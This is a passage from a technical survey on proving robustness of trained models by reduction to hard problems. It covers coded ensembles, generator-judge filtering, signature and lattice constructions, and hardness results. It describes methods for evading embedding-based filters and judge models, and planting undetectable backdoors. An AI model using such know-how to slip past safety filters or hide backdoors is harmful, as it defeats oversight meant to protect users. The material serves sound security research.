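To label an image, the server runs all M networks and compares their M answers with the codewords. If the nearest codeword differs from the answers in fewer than rM places, the server returns that codeword's class. Otherwise it abstains. The threshold r has to be higher than the networks' error rate on non-adversarial images, or the server will abstain on too many of them.

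With M = 200 and r = 0.05, the server tolerates fewer than 10 mismatches. The codewords of two classes differ in about 100 places, so an attacker has to flip the outputs of roughly 80 networks or more, all in the right places, without knowing which classes each network groups together.

Shi and colleagues' assumption concerns a single network. The image, a target class t and a change to the image are fixed first. Then the coins are tossed, on condition that y and t get opposite labels, and the network is trained. The assumption is that, with probability at least d, the change fails to flip the network's answer. With d = 0.2, each possible change fails on at least a fifth of the networks. In the asymptotic version, d may shrink as the number of classes N grows, but more slowly than 1/Nᶜ for every c > 0.

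The bound for the whole ensemble follows from a short calculation. The codewords of y and t agree in about half of the places, and there the attacker needs no flip. In the other half the attacker needs a flip and fails to get it with probability at least d. The altered image should therefore miss t's codeword in at least dM/2 places on average, while the server accepts t only if there are fewer than rM misses. If r is below d/2, the attacker needs luck, and the probability of enough luck is at most

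exp(−2M(d/2 − r)²).

For d = 0.2 and r = 0.05, this is 0.37 with 200 networks and 0.000045 with 2,000. The designer can therefore make attacks less likely to succeed by raising M, and an ordinary network has no such parameter. To reach the lower figure, the server must train 2,000 networks and run them all on every image.

These figures are for an attacker who aims at one particular class. If any wrong label counts as success, the proof in the appendix adds up the chances for all N − 1 wrong classes, but the stated bound omits this factor of N − 1. With ten classes, including it raises the bound for 2,000 networks to 0.0004 and the bound for 200 networks above 1, which guarantees nothing.

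### The trouble with queries

The calculation holds for a change that the attacker picks without any information about the coin tosses, but a real attacker can send images to the server and learn from the labels. The reduction has to turn such an attacker into a solver for the single-network problem, which allows no queries. It trains the other M − 1 networks itself, answers the attacker's queries with them, and uses whatever change the attacker produces. This works as long as the missing network would not have altered any of the answers.

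Shi and colleagues argue that an answer would almost never depend on one network. It does so only if the other networks' outputs lie at the edge between accepting a class and abstaining, and very few of the possible output strings lie there. But this count treats every string as equally likely. For an ordinary photograph, a working classifier's outputs lie close to one codeword. With M = 200 and r = 0.05, a photograph on which each network errs 5 per cent of the time lands on the edge about one time in eight. The argument therefore fails for queries that an attacker would naturally send.

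A cruder argument still proves part of the theorem. Each answer is one of N + 1 possibilities, so Q queries have at most (N + 1)^Q possible sequences of answers, and the attacker can end up with at most that many different changes. Summing the bound over these changes multiplies it by (N + 1)^Q. With ten classes and 2,000 networks, the bound is about 0.005 after one query, 0.54 after three, and more than 1 after four. Covering 1,000 queries would require about 480,000 networks.

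The cruder argument has one advantage in that it allows adaptive queries, meaning queries that depend on earlier answers. The theorem by Shi and colleagues applies only if the attacker fixes all queries beforehand, which they acknowledge leaves out important attacks. Attacks that trace the boundary between two labels need at least 10,000 adaptive queries, far more than either argument can cover in practice.

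### How good is the assumption?

The assumption does well on Naor's test. To refute it, someone publishes an image and a change, and anybody can then train a few dozen networks with fresh coin tosses and count how many flip. The assumption is also weaker than the conclusion, since it requires only that attacks on one network fail a fifth of the time. But it is still an assumption about the robustness of networks. It also does not really involve a hard problem, because it states that every change fails on at least a certain share of the networks, however the attacker finds it and however much computing power that takes.

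Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 40 networks with random labels, used a separate, ordinary classifier to compute changes to the test images, and counted how many networks each change flipped. The assumption held up for most pairs of classes, but many images could be pushed towards "frog" with a high success rate. One such weak class is enough for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs are so distinctive that each network learns to detect them regardless of the coin tosses.

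The test could also have been much harsher. Ten classes with y and t on opposite sides allow only 2⁸ = 256 labellings. An attacker could train a network for each labelling and search directly for a change that flips the outputs of most of these networks. The changes in the experiment instead came from a classifier that had never been trained on a random labelling.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, using ten rounds of queries, which the theorem does not cover. The ensemble resisted well when r was small. However, the attacker trained only a simple two-layer network to imitate the server, and abstentions counted as successes for the defence. Shi and colleagues point out that stronger attacks had already broken several other defences that looked good in their first tests. Training the ensemble's networks on adversarial examples,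 the usual way to make networks robust, also raises each network's ordinary error rate, so r has to go up and the guarantee gets weaker.

### Assuming that the parts are secure

Cryptographers often prove that a large system is secure by assuming that its components are. Villa and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for a pair of models, a generator and a judge. The generator proposes an answer that should meet one condition, such as being helpful. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the answer meets a different condition, such as being harmless. The user receives the answer if the judge accepts it and nothing otherwise.

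The theorem bounds the pair's failure rate under attack by the sum of the two models' failure rates under attack. Suppose the generator fails 2 per cent of the time without an adversary and an attacker can raise that by up to 3 percentage points, while the judge fails 1 per cent of the time and an attacker can raise that by up to 4. Each model then fails at most 5 per cent of the time under attack, so the pair fails at most 10 per cent of the time.

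The proof converts an attacker on the generator-judge pair into an attacker on each model. To attack the generator, the reduction trains its own judge if it needs one, runs the original attacker against the pair, and submits the resulting prompt. To attack the judge, it trains a generator, runs the attacker's prompt through it, and submits the prompt with the answer. Whenever the original attacker wins, the generator has given an unhelpful answer or the judge has made a wrong decision. This holds only if an empty reply counts as acceptable after a correct refusal. Otherwise, a harmful request would make the pair fail even though neither model had made a mistake.

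Rogaway's proof for signatures on hashed messages has the same structure, because every forgery breaks either the hash function or the underlying signature scheme. Both are simpler than the combined scheme, and people have tried to break them for years. In the theorem about the two models, the generator does not have to be harmless, so harmlessness depends entirely on the judge. The judge is another trained model, and Villa and colleagues expect it to be about as complex as the generator. They add that this may be unavoidable, citing Ball and colleagues' work on filters.

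The assumption that the judge is secure also does poorly on Naor's test. To confirm that an attacker has fooled the judge, a referee must know whether the answer was harmful, and for many kinds of harm no program can determine that. The theorem is more useful when the judge enforces a checkable rule, such as a list of accounts that an agent may pay. An ordinary program can then replace the trained judge, and its failure rate may be zero.

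### Assumptions that fell in 2026

Even an assumption that meets every condition can be false. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) about a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of constraints, each on at most three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Under ETH, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. Researchers have shown that hundreds of other problems are hard if ETH is true.

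OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the proof on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, two days later. Anthropic also published a refutation. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the new algorithms take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps.

This is only slightly less than exponential. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithms would save nothing at 65,536 variables and would reduce the exponent by a quarter at 2⁶⁴ variables. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes them as unlikely to be practical.

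According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), the strong version of ETH and the 3SUM conjecture were also refuted in the same month. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The conjecture was that this takes about n² steps for n numbers, but a new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the running time, even if each step takes as long as before.

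The reductions from 3-SAT to other problems all remain valid, but they have lost their starting assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Brunner and colleagues replace it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps, for any ε > 0, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. With this weaker assumption, the old reductions give slightly weaker conclusions. For planar 3-SAT, where the graph of the formula can be drawn without crossings, ETH ruled out algorithms with 2^(o(√n)) steps, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

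Reductions in the opposite direction extend the new algorithms to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that any problem with a suitable reduction to 3-SAT now has a subexponential algorithm too. One such problem is finding a smallest set of points that touches every line in a network.

A security proof remains valid in the same limited sense. Suppose a reduction multiplies the attacker's work by 2³⁰, and the best algorithm for P improves from 2⁸⁰ steps to 2⁶⁰. The guaranteed minimum work for an attack falls from 2⁵⁰ steps to 2³⁰. If P becomes easy, the implication still holds but no longer guarantees any security. The scheme may still be secure, because a method for solving P need not break it. Likewise, a robust classifier with such a proof could stay robust, but its developer would no longer have proof of its robustness.

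The losses also affected cryptography in everyday use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical and were there from the start. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. The statement does not name any algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell from it which security proofs relied on an assumption that has failed. A solution to a public challenge of Naor's kind could show which problem had been broken without revealing the method.

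Those newer standards rest on lattice problems. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers add to make encryption faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)), far below exponential, when the number of structured components is fixed and the size n of each one grows. The standards instead keep n at 256 and add components, and at their smallest settings the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises users to change nothing for now, although he thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys.

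Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on lattices without the extra structure, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH. These attacks need no quantum computer, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

Cryptographers prepare for such losses by making assumptions replaceable. The group recommends systems that can switch schemes quickly, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, had already argued for such combinations. He reasoned that anyone who breaks one assumption can reduce trust in any other. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. A network with a hard problem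 built into its weights would be more difficult to move, because replacing the problem would probably require retraining the network.

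## Has robustness of a network been reduced to a standard cryptographic problem?

Robustness has been reduced to a standard cryptographic problem for two special kinds of model. In 2019, Garg and colleagues constructed classifiers that an efficient attacker can fool with small changes only by forging a digital signature. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that for certain deep networks, anyone who finds two inputs with almost identical outputs can solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard. Neither construction needs an unproved assumption about how trained networks behave, whereas the ensemble of Shi and colleagues does.

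### Signed inputs

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key can compute a short string, the signature, for any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing a signature on another one. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Garg and colleagues begin with any classifier h that mislabels a share α of ordinary inputs and that an attacker can fool by changing b bits. They leave h unchanged but change the task so that every input comes with a signature. A new classifier checks the signature before it runs h. If the signature is invalid, the new classifier outputs the rejection symbol, and an adversary who altered the input loses the robustness game.

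If all inputs shared one pair of keys, the new classifier would need the verification key, which labelled examples do not reveal, and nobody without the signing key could generate further examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate new keys for each input and include the verification key in the input. But then an adversary could generate its own keys, sign an altered image and swap in its own verification key. To prevent this, they encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the original key as long as only a limited share of the bits have changed. An adversary who may change only that many bits cannot make the decoder return a different key.

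An example for the new task is made like this:

1. Draw an ordinary input x with its label y.
2. Generate a signing key and a verification key, and compute a signature σ on x.
3. Encode the verification key as a codeword c of n bits.
4. Output (x, σ, c) with the label y, and throw the signing key away.

The new classifier decodes c, checks that σ is a valid signature on x, and returns h(x) if it is.

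Suppose an efficient adversary beats this classifier while changing no more bits than the code can correct. The reduction turns it into a forger:

1. Receive a verification key from the challenger in the signature game, draw an example (x, y), and ask the challenger to sign x.
2. Encode the key, assemble the input (x, σ, c), and give it to the adversary with the label y.
3. When the adversary returns (x′, σ′, c′), output σ′ as a signature on x′.

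The codeword c′ still decodes to the challenger's key. If the classifier did not reject, σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under that key. If x′ differs from x, the challenger never signed it, so σ′ is a forgery. If x′ equals x, the classifier returns h(x), which is wrong only at the ordinary error rate. The adversary wins with probability at most α plus the negligible chance of a forgery. The reduction is tight because it runs the adversary only once.

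An adversary with unlimited time can fool the new classifier by changing b bits of x to fool h, then trying every possible signature until it finds one that is valid for the altered input. Suppose signatures have 512 bits and verification keys 256, which are common sizes, and the codeword has 10,240 bits and survives 1,024 errors. If 20 changes fool h, the unlimited adversary needs at most 532 changes to fool the new classifier, while an efficient adversary fails even with 1,024. The new classifier is computationally robust because adversarial examples exist but nobody can find them in a feasible time.

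This gap widens as n grows only if the signatures stay much shorter than the codeword. Garg and colleagues get such signatures by assuming that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. The weaker assumption that inverting the function on k-bit inputs takes about 2^(k^δ) steps, for some fixed δ > 0, would be enough. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are only slightly faster than exponential and do not contradict this weaker assumption.

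The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Flipping a single bit of x makes the classifier reject, unless the old signature is also valid for the new input. Rejection counts as a success for the defender in the game, but it leaves a car that has to read a traffic sign without an answer. The signatures also do not show who made an input. Anyone allowed to change more bits than the code can correct can replace the keys.

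A designer who is free to add data to the input could do without cryptography by appending a copy of x encoded with an error-correcting code. The classifier would decode the copy, ignore everything else and return h(x), and no small change could alter the result, however much computing power the attacker had. Signatures save space when x is long, because the code has to protect only a short key. But the theorem is mainly valuable because it proves that the gap can exist. According to Garg and colleagues, nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier resist attack.

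They also strengthen the result to cover a whole task. Other researchers had used cryptographic assumptions to design tasks for which no efficient training procedure can produce a classifier that resists attackers with unlimited computing power, a property called information-theoretic robustness. Adding signatures to such a task gives one where efficient training still cannot achieve this, but where a classifier that resists attackers with limited computing power exists.

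### A classifier that always has to answer

Garg and colleagues have another construction, with two labels, 0 and 1, for classifiers that are not allowed to reject an input. An input consists of a message x and a verification key, both encoded with error-correcting codes, followed by n copies of a string σ. This string is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid, and 0 otherwise.

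With a single copy, an adversary could turn a 1 into a 0 by damaging one bit. With n copies, it has to damage every copy, which takes at least n changes, and the game allows only a fixed fraction of n. To turn a 0 into a 1, the adversary needs just one valid signature on x, but that would be a forgery. An efficient adversary therefore wins with negligible probability, and the classifier also makes no ordinary errors.

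An adversary with unlimited computing power can search for a valid signature and write it over one of the copies. The attack works whenever the label is 0, which is half the time, so it reduces the classifier's accuracy to at most 50%.

This construction doesn't use the rejection symbol, but the task is even more artificial. The classifier is a fixed program that checks signatures, and no part of it is learned from data.

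### Why such a gap requires hard problems

Both constructions use cryptography to separate efficient attackers from unlimited ones. Garg and colleagues prove that such a separation requires some kind of computational hardness. Suppose efficient attackers win the robustness game with probability at most α, unlimited attackers win with probability at least β, and β is noticeably larger than α. If training, drawing examples and measuring distances are all efficient, then it is possible to generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability.

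The proof turns the attacker's task into a formula. For a trained classifier h and a sampled example (x, y), the formula encodes the statement "x′ is within b changes of x, and h(x′) is not y". Its main variables are the bits of x′, so any solution contains an adversarial example. The formula therefore has a solution with probability at least β, and an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α.

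If β is 0.9 and α is 0.5, half of these formulas may still be easy. The next step combines many of them into one large formula, which is solved by finding solutions to at least 70 per cent of its parts. A large enough formula almost always has a solution, but Garg and colleagues show that every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of these large formulas. Requiring solutions to many of them at once reduces the success rate to a negligible level.

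It follows that if P equals NP, attackers can efficiently find adversarial examples about as often as they exist. An unconditional proof of a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers would therefore prove that P and NP are different. However a classifier is designed, proving that it resists efficient attackers requires an unproved assumption unless it also resists unlimited ones.

The hardness that follows from a gap may not be enough for cryptography. A one-way function requires a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions, but someone who trains h and writes down the formula does not know an adversarial example, which would be the solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness implies that one-way functions exist.

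Not every task allows a gap between efficient and unlimited attacks. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) contrasts the signature construction with work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who give an efficient attack that is as strong as an unlimited one when the coordinates of the input are independent. The coordinates of a signed input are far from independent, because the signature depends on the whole message.

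### Collisions under a random first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa study a failure in which two different inputs have outputs that are too similar, whereas in the robustness game a small change to the input has too large an effect. This matters for embedding models, which turn texts or images into lists of numbers so that software can compare them by distance. If an attacker can give a forbidden image nearly the same numbers as a harmless one, a filter that relies on those distances will miss it.

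The networks have the form F(x) = g(Ax), with three restrictions:

- A is a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- g stands for all the later layers. Training may set their weights freely as long as g multiplies the distance between any two points by at least μ and at most ν, for fixed positive numbers μ and ν.
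- The inputs are lists of n whole numbers between −B and B.

Random matrices like A are a standard tool for compressing data. In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a random projection roughly preserves the distances within any limited set of points chosen beforehand. But an attacker can look at A before choosing the points. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the guarantee still holds in that case.

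If inputs can be any real numbers, an attacker can easily find two with exactly the same output. Since A has more columns than rows, the equation Az = 0 has a nonzero solution z, which ordinary linear algebra finds, and the inputs x and x + z then have the same output. Limiting the size of the inputs does not help alone, because the attacker can scale z down. Allowing only whole numbers does not help alone either, because the attacker can scale z up until rounding has little effect. With both restrictions, the attacker cannot scale z up that far, so rounding matters.

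The 2026 paper includes an experiment with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small greyscale image, and 256 outputs from the first layer. A short calculation for images of this size, with pixel values from 0 to 255, shows the size of the gap between the collisions that exist and those that are easy to find.

| Pair of images | Typical difference in each output of A |
|---|---|
| Two images with random pixels | about 3,000 |
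| An image, and the same image plus a rounded solution of Az = 0 | about 8 |
| An image, and the same image with one pixel one level brighter | about 1 |
| The closest pair that must exist | under 0.001 |

The 8 comes from rounding 784 numbers with a typical error of 0.29 each, since √784 × 0.29 is about 8. The last row comes from counting. An image has 6,272 bits, or 24.5 for each of the 256 outputs, so there are far too many images for every pair to differ by 0.001 or more in at least one output.

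The theorem concerns the range below 1. If the lattice assumption is true, then for any fixed ε > 0 no efficient algorithm can find two inputs whose first-layer outputs all agree to within 1/m^ε. The statement is asymptotic, so it gives no exact limit for m = 256.

### From a collision to a lattice problem

The reduction receives a random matrix A and has to find a list z of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that every entry of Az is close to zero. It uses an attacker on the network as follows:

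1. Train the later layers g on top of A, as an honest developer would.
2. Give the attacker the complete network, including A and all the weights of g.
3. When the attacker returns two different inputs x₁ and x₂ whose outputs are at most δ apart, output z = x₁ − x₂.

The entries of z are whole numbers between −2B and 2B, and at least one is not zero. Because g shrinks no distance by more than the factor μ, the points Ax₁ and Ax₂ are at most δ/μ apart. Their difference is Az, so no entry of Az is larger than δ/μ. If δ is at most μ/m^ε, the attacker has solved the problem that was assumed to be infeasible.

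White-box access gives the attacker no advantage here, because the network contains no secret. This differs greatly from the ensemble of Shi and colleagues, which is safe only while its coin tosses stay hidden, and from most attempts to protect a model by restricting access to it.

The remaining step is to connect z with lattices. A lattice consists of all the points reachable by adding and subtracting a few given vectors, called a basis, any number of times. Finding short vectors in a lattice is hard when the basis vectors are long. In a 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues make the connection through an intermediate problem called continuous learning with errors. In this problem, a challenger hands over A and a list b of n numbers between −1/2 and 1/2, and the task is to tell whether b is random or was computed from A. In the second case, the challenger computed sA + e, where s is a secret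 list of numbers and e is tiny random noise, and then subtracted the nearest whole number from each entry.

An algorithm that finds z can be used to tell whether b contains the secret or is random. The test multiplies each entry of b by the matching entry of z, adds up the products and subtracts the nearest whole number. If b contains the secret, the result is s(Az) plus the effect of the noise. Both terms are tiny, so the result is close to zero. This step needs z to consist of whole numbers, since otherwise the parts that the challenger dropped would leave a remainder. If b is random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. The result therefore lies within 1/4 of zero nearly always when b contains the secret, but only half the time when b is random.

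Earlier work had shown that anyone who can solve this intermediate problem for random A can also find approximate solutions to standard lattice problems for every lattice. The assumption is attractive because it makes a randomly drawn first layer hard to attack unless those problems are easy to approximate for all lattices. Assuming only that P ≠ NP gives no such guarantee for random instances.

*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) shows more directly how this can be true, for a version in which z consists of +1s and −1s. The basis of any lattice divides space into identical cells. The reduction draws many random vectors from a wide normal distribution and records only where each one lands within its cell. These positions are almost perfectly uniform, whatever the lattice looks like, so they form a random matrix on which the solver should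 work. The solver returns signs that make the positions add up to nearly zero. With the same signs, the original vectors have a sum close to a lattice point. Correcting the small error gives a lattice vector shorter than those in the basis.

The best lattice algorithms that Vafa and Vaikuntanathan describe take time roughly exponential in the dimension to find solutions of the quality needed here. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 exploits extra algebraic structure that these lattices lack. Anthropic has said that the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are unrelated to its lattice papers.

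### What the later layers cost

The guarantee for the whole network is μ times the guarantee for the first layer, and μ gets smaller with depth. The paper uses an activation function called the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed slope. With a slope of 0.1, two points whose coordinates are all negative end up ten times closer together. If the network has five such layers and its weight matrices preserve length exactly, μ is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so the guarantee for the whole network is 100,000 times weaker than for the first layer. With a slope of 0.01, the default in the software library PyTorch, it is ten billion times weaker. Weight matrices that shrink some directions weaken the guarantee further.

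The distance between most pairs of points shrinks much less than in the worst case. If about half the coordinates are positive at each layer, five layers with a slope of 0.1 reduce a typical distance to about 18 per cent of its original value. But the attacker chooses the pair, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. In a deep network, the guaranteed distance may be smaller than the smallest distance between any two distinct outputs, in which case the theorem excludes nothing.

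An ordinary ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, so its slope there is 0, μ is 0, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Some of these networks can in fact be attacked. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficient algorithm for inputs of +1s and −1s that works when n is large enough compared with m. With constant probability, it finds two very different inputs for which every entry of Ax is positive. If the next step keeps only the signs, the two outputs are identical. For a ReLU without added constants, the attacker can reverse the sign of both inputs, which makes every entry negative, and the ReLU then maps both to zero. Later layers cannot undo the collision because they receive the same numbers for both inputs.

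Benedetti and colleagues also consider activation functions that switch many times between −1 and +1. They prove that such a layer resists online algorithms, which read A one column at a time and must fix each coordinate of the input before seeing the next column. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only collisions between very different inputs and does not rule out other kinds of algorithm. No reduction from a standard problem is known for these layers.

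Ordinary classifiers fall outside the theorem for another reason. A network that sorts images into ten classes usually ends with ten outputs, so some later layer has to reduce the dimension of its input. Any matrix that does this sends some directions to zero, which makes μ 0 again. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa therefore trained an embedding model, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small images of clothing. A linear classifier on top of the embedding reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The restricted architecture can learn something useful, but the guarantee applies only to the embedding, not the labels.

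The sizes in this experiment also fit the theory poorly. For inputs of +1s and −1s, the proof by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan needs n to grow much faster than m, and they leave open the case where n is a fixed multiple of m. In the experiment, n is about three times m.

### How much the two results protect

Neither proof uses anything that the model has learned. The hardness comes from a part that the designer added and that training does not change. The signature construction works for any h, even one that returns random labels, in the sense that an efficient attacker cannot make it noticeably worse. The lattice construction works even if g does nothing, and training can only weaken its guarantee by lowering μ.

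When inputs are signed, the designer can switch signature schemes without retraining h, although every input then needs a new signature. This helps if somebody finds a serious weakness in the scheme, as Anthropic did for HAWK in July 2026. A failure of the lattice assumption would take more work to fix, because the designer would have to replace A and retrain everything above it. The same hardness can also give a dishonest trainer a private advantage over everyone else who uses the model.

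The more serious limitation is that the lattice theorem rules out only extremely close collisions, which an attacker may not need. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a sandal to pass for a boot, and the first layer again has 784 inputs and 256 outputs. The attacker subtracts the boot from the sandal, keeps the part of the difference that A maps to zero, and adds that part to the boot. On average it accounts for 528/784, or about two thirds, of the squared difference, so the result resembles a noisy picture of a sandal. If pixel values leave the permitted range, the attacker can lower the contrast of both pictures first. After rounding, each output of A differs from the boot's by only about 8, roughly the effect of making 65 pixels of the boot one level brighter. Since g cannot stretch distances by more than a factor of ν, the final outputs stay close too.

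This attack does not contradict the theorem, which assumes differences below 1. But a filter that compares embeddings by distance has to treat two nearly identical pictures of a boot as a match, so it would probably accept the sandal too. Bogdanov and colleagues analysed the rounding method themselves in 2025.

The 2025 paper suggests a way towards a more useful guarantee. The lattice result concerns distances between lists of numbers, while users care about differences in meaning. If somebody could build a map that always places inputs with different meanings far apart, a random projection could compress its output without making close collisions easy to find. Bogdanov and colleagues do not try to build such a map, which in practice would probably be a trained network. The lattice argument gives no reason to think that this network would be free of collisions.

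## Why do many reductions show that safe models are hard to obtain?

Most reductions that link trained models to hard problems prove that safety is hard to achieve. The stream-cipher proof turns an attacker into a solver for a hard problem, so attackers fail if the problem is hard. A reduction can also turn a developer into a solver. If anyone who efficiently trains a robust classifier for some task could also break a secure cipher, then nobody can efficiently train one. The same argument applies to a defender who tries to detect bad models.

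### Tasks that no efficient developer can learn robustly

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers had adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or people have not found the right algorithm yet. They argued against the second reason by showing that, under a standard assumption about the data, an algorithm with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples if one exists. They also built a task in which computation is the obstacle, but proved this only for algorithms that learn from averages over the data.

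*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced that restriction with a cryptographic assumption. It used the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which works with a public number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the generator's output from random bits, but no efficient algorithm can do so without them if recognising squares modulo N is infeasible (the quadratic residuosity assumption).

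The task is to separate generator outputs from random strings, and each input begins with its own label, 0 for an output and 1 for a random string. Learning this is easy, because a classifier only has to read the first bit. But an attacker can set that bit to 0. Suppose a developer could efficiently train a classifier that withstands this. The reduction receives a string r of unknown origin and does the following:

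1. Generate labelled examples using N, and train the developer's classifier on them.
2. Put a 0 in front of r and give the result to the classifier.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if the classifier returns 0, and "random" if it returns 1.

The classifier receives either an ordinary example of class 0 or an example of class 1 with one bit changed. A robust classifier labels both correctly, so the reduction breaks the generator.

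A robust classifier does exist. Generator outputs are so rare that a random string is almost never close to one, and an algorithm with unlimited time could search for an output near the input. Bubeck and colleagues thought that knowing the primes made this search efficient. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) found that the primes help only with an unaltered output, so the classifier has to try every way of undoing the attacker's changes. For 10,000 bits and five changes, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways. Whether the primes allow anything faster seems to depend on open questions in number theory.

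Degwekar and colleagues closed the gap with a pseudorandom function F_k, whose value on a new input looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key k. Each example contains a string x and an extra bit, both protected by an error-correcting code. The extra bit is F_k(x) in class 0 and the opposite in class 1, and the label again comes first. Someone who knows k can decode the example, compute F_k(x) and compare it with the extra bit, even if an attacker has changed an eighth of the bits. Without k, classifying an example whose label has been overwritten requires predicting F_k(x), so no efficiently learned classifier does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

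The task is somewhat artificial, since it would be just as hard without an attacker if the examples did not start with their labels. A second task avoids this. It relies on the hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of solving a system of linear equations over bits when some of the equations are wrong. One class consists of the codewords of a linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can use linear algebra to separate the classes and even generate new examples, but this stops working once an attacker flips a few random bits. With secret information about the code, an efficient classifier can tolerate a number of changes proportional to √m in a string of m bits, but the learner cannot efficiently find an equally robust classifier.

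In other tasks, robust classifiers exist but none is efficient, so unlimited training would not help either. Degwekar and colleagues prove, without any unproved assumption, that such tasks exist.

### What cryptography would gain from a failure

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that a program can generate examples for a task and a robust classifier exists, but one efficient attack defeats every classifier that can be learned efficiently. Then one-way functions exist. After the attack alters examples of both classes, the robust classifier can still separate them, so the two collections differ, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Cryptographers know how to build a one-way function from any such pair. Garg and colleagues similarly derive hard problems from a gap between efficient and computationally unlimited attackers.

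Some tasks would even give a form of public-key encryption. To send a bit, the sender runs the attack on a new example from the class that matches the bit, and the recipient uses the robust classifier to read it. The sender must be able to generate examples, and the recipient must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier, which nobody can do for photographs of cats and dogs.

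Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either developers can learn robust classifiers or cryptographers get new tools. They would be very surprised if classifying images produced even a one-way function. They therefore suggest that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is an efficient way to find one, but it hasn't been discovered yet.

The theorem gives only limited support for this optimism, because it requires a single attack that works against every learned classifier, while real attackers usually adapt their attack to the classifier they target. Developers would still fail if every efficiently learned classifier had its own weakness but no single attack exploited them all, and Degwekar and colleagues know of no way to construct a one-way function in that case.

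### Detecting a bad model

Reductions also show that unsafe models and harmful prompts can be hard to detect. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs and behave normally otherwise. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for certain training methods, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model reveals. Ball and colleagues proved, also under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

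In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender the easier job of judging a single input while the model is in use. Their game concerns a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from the distribution.
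3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
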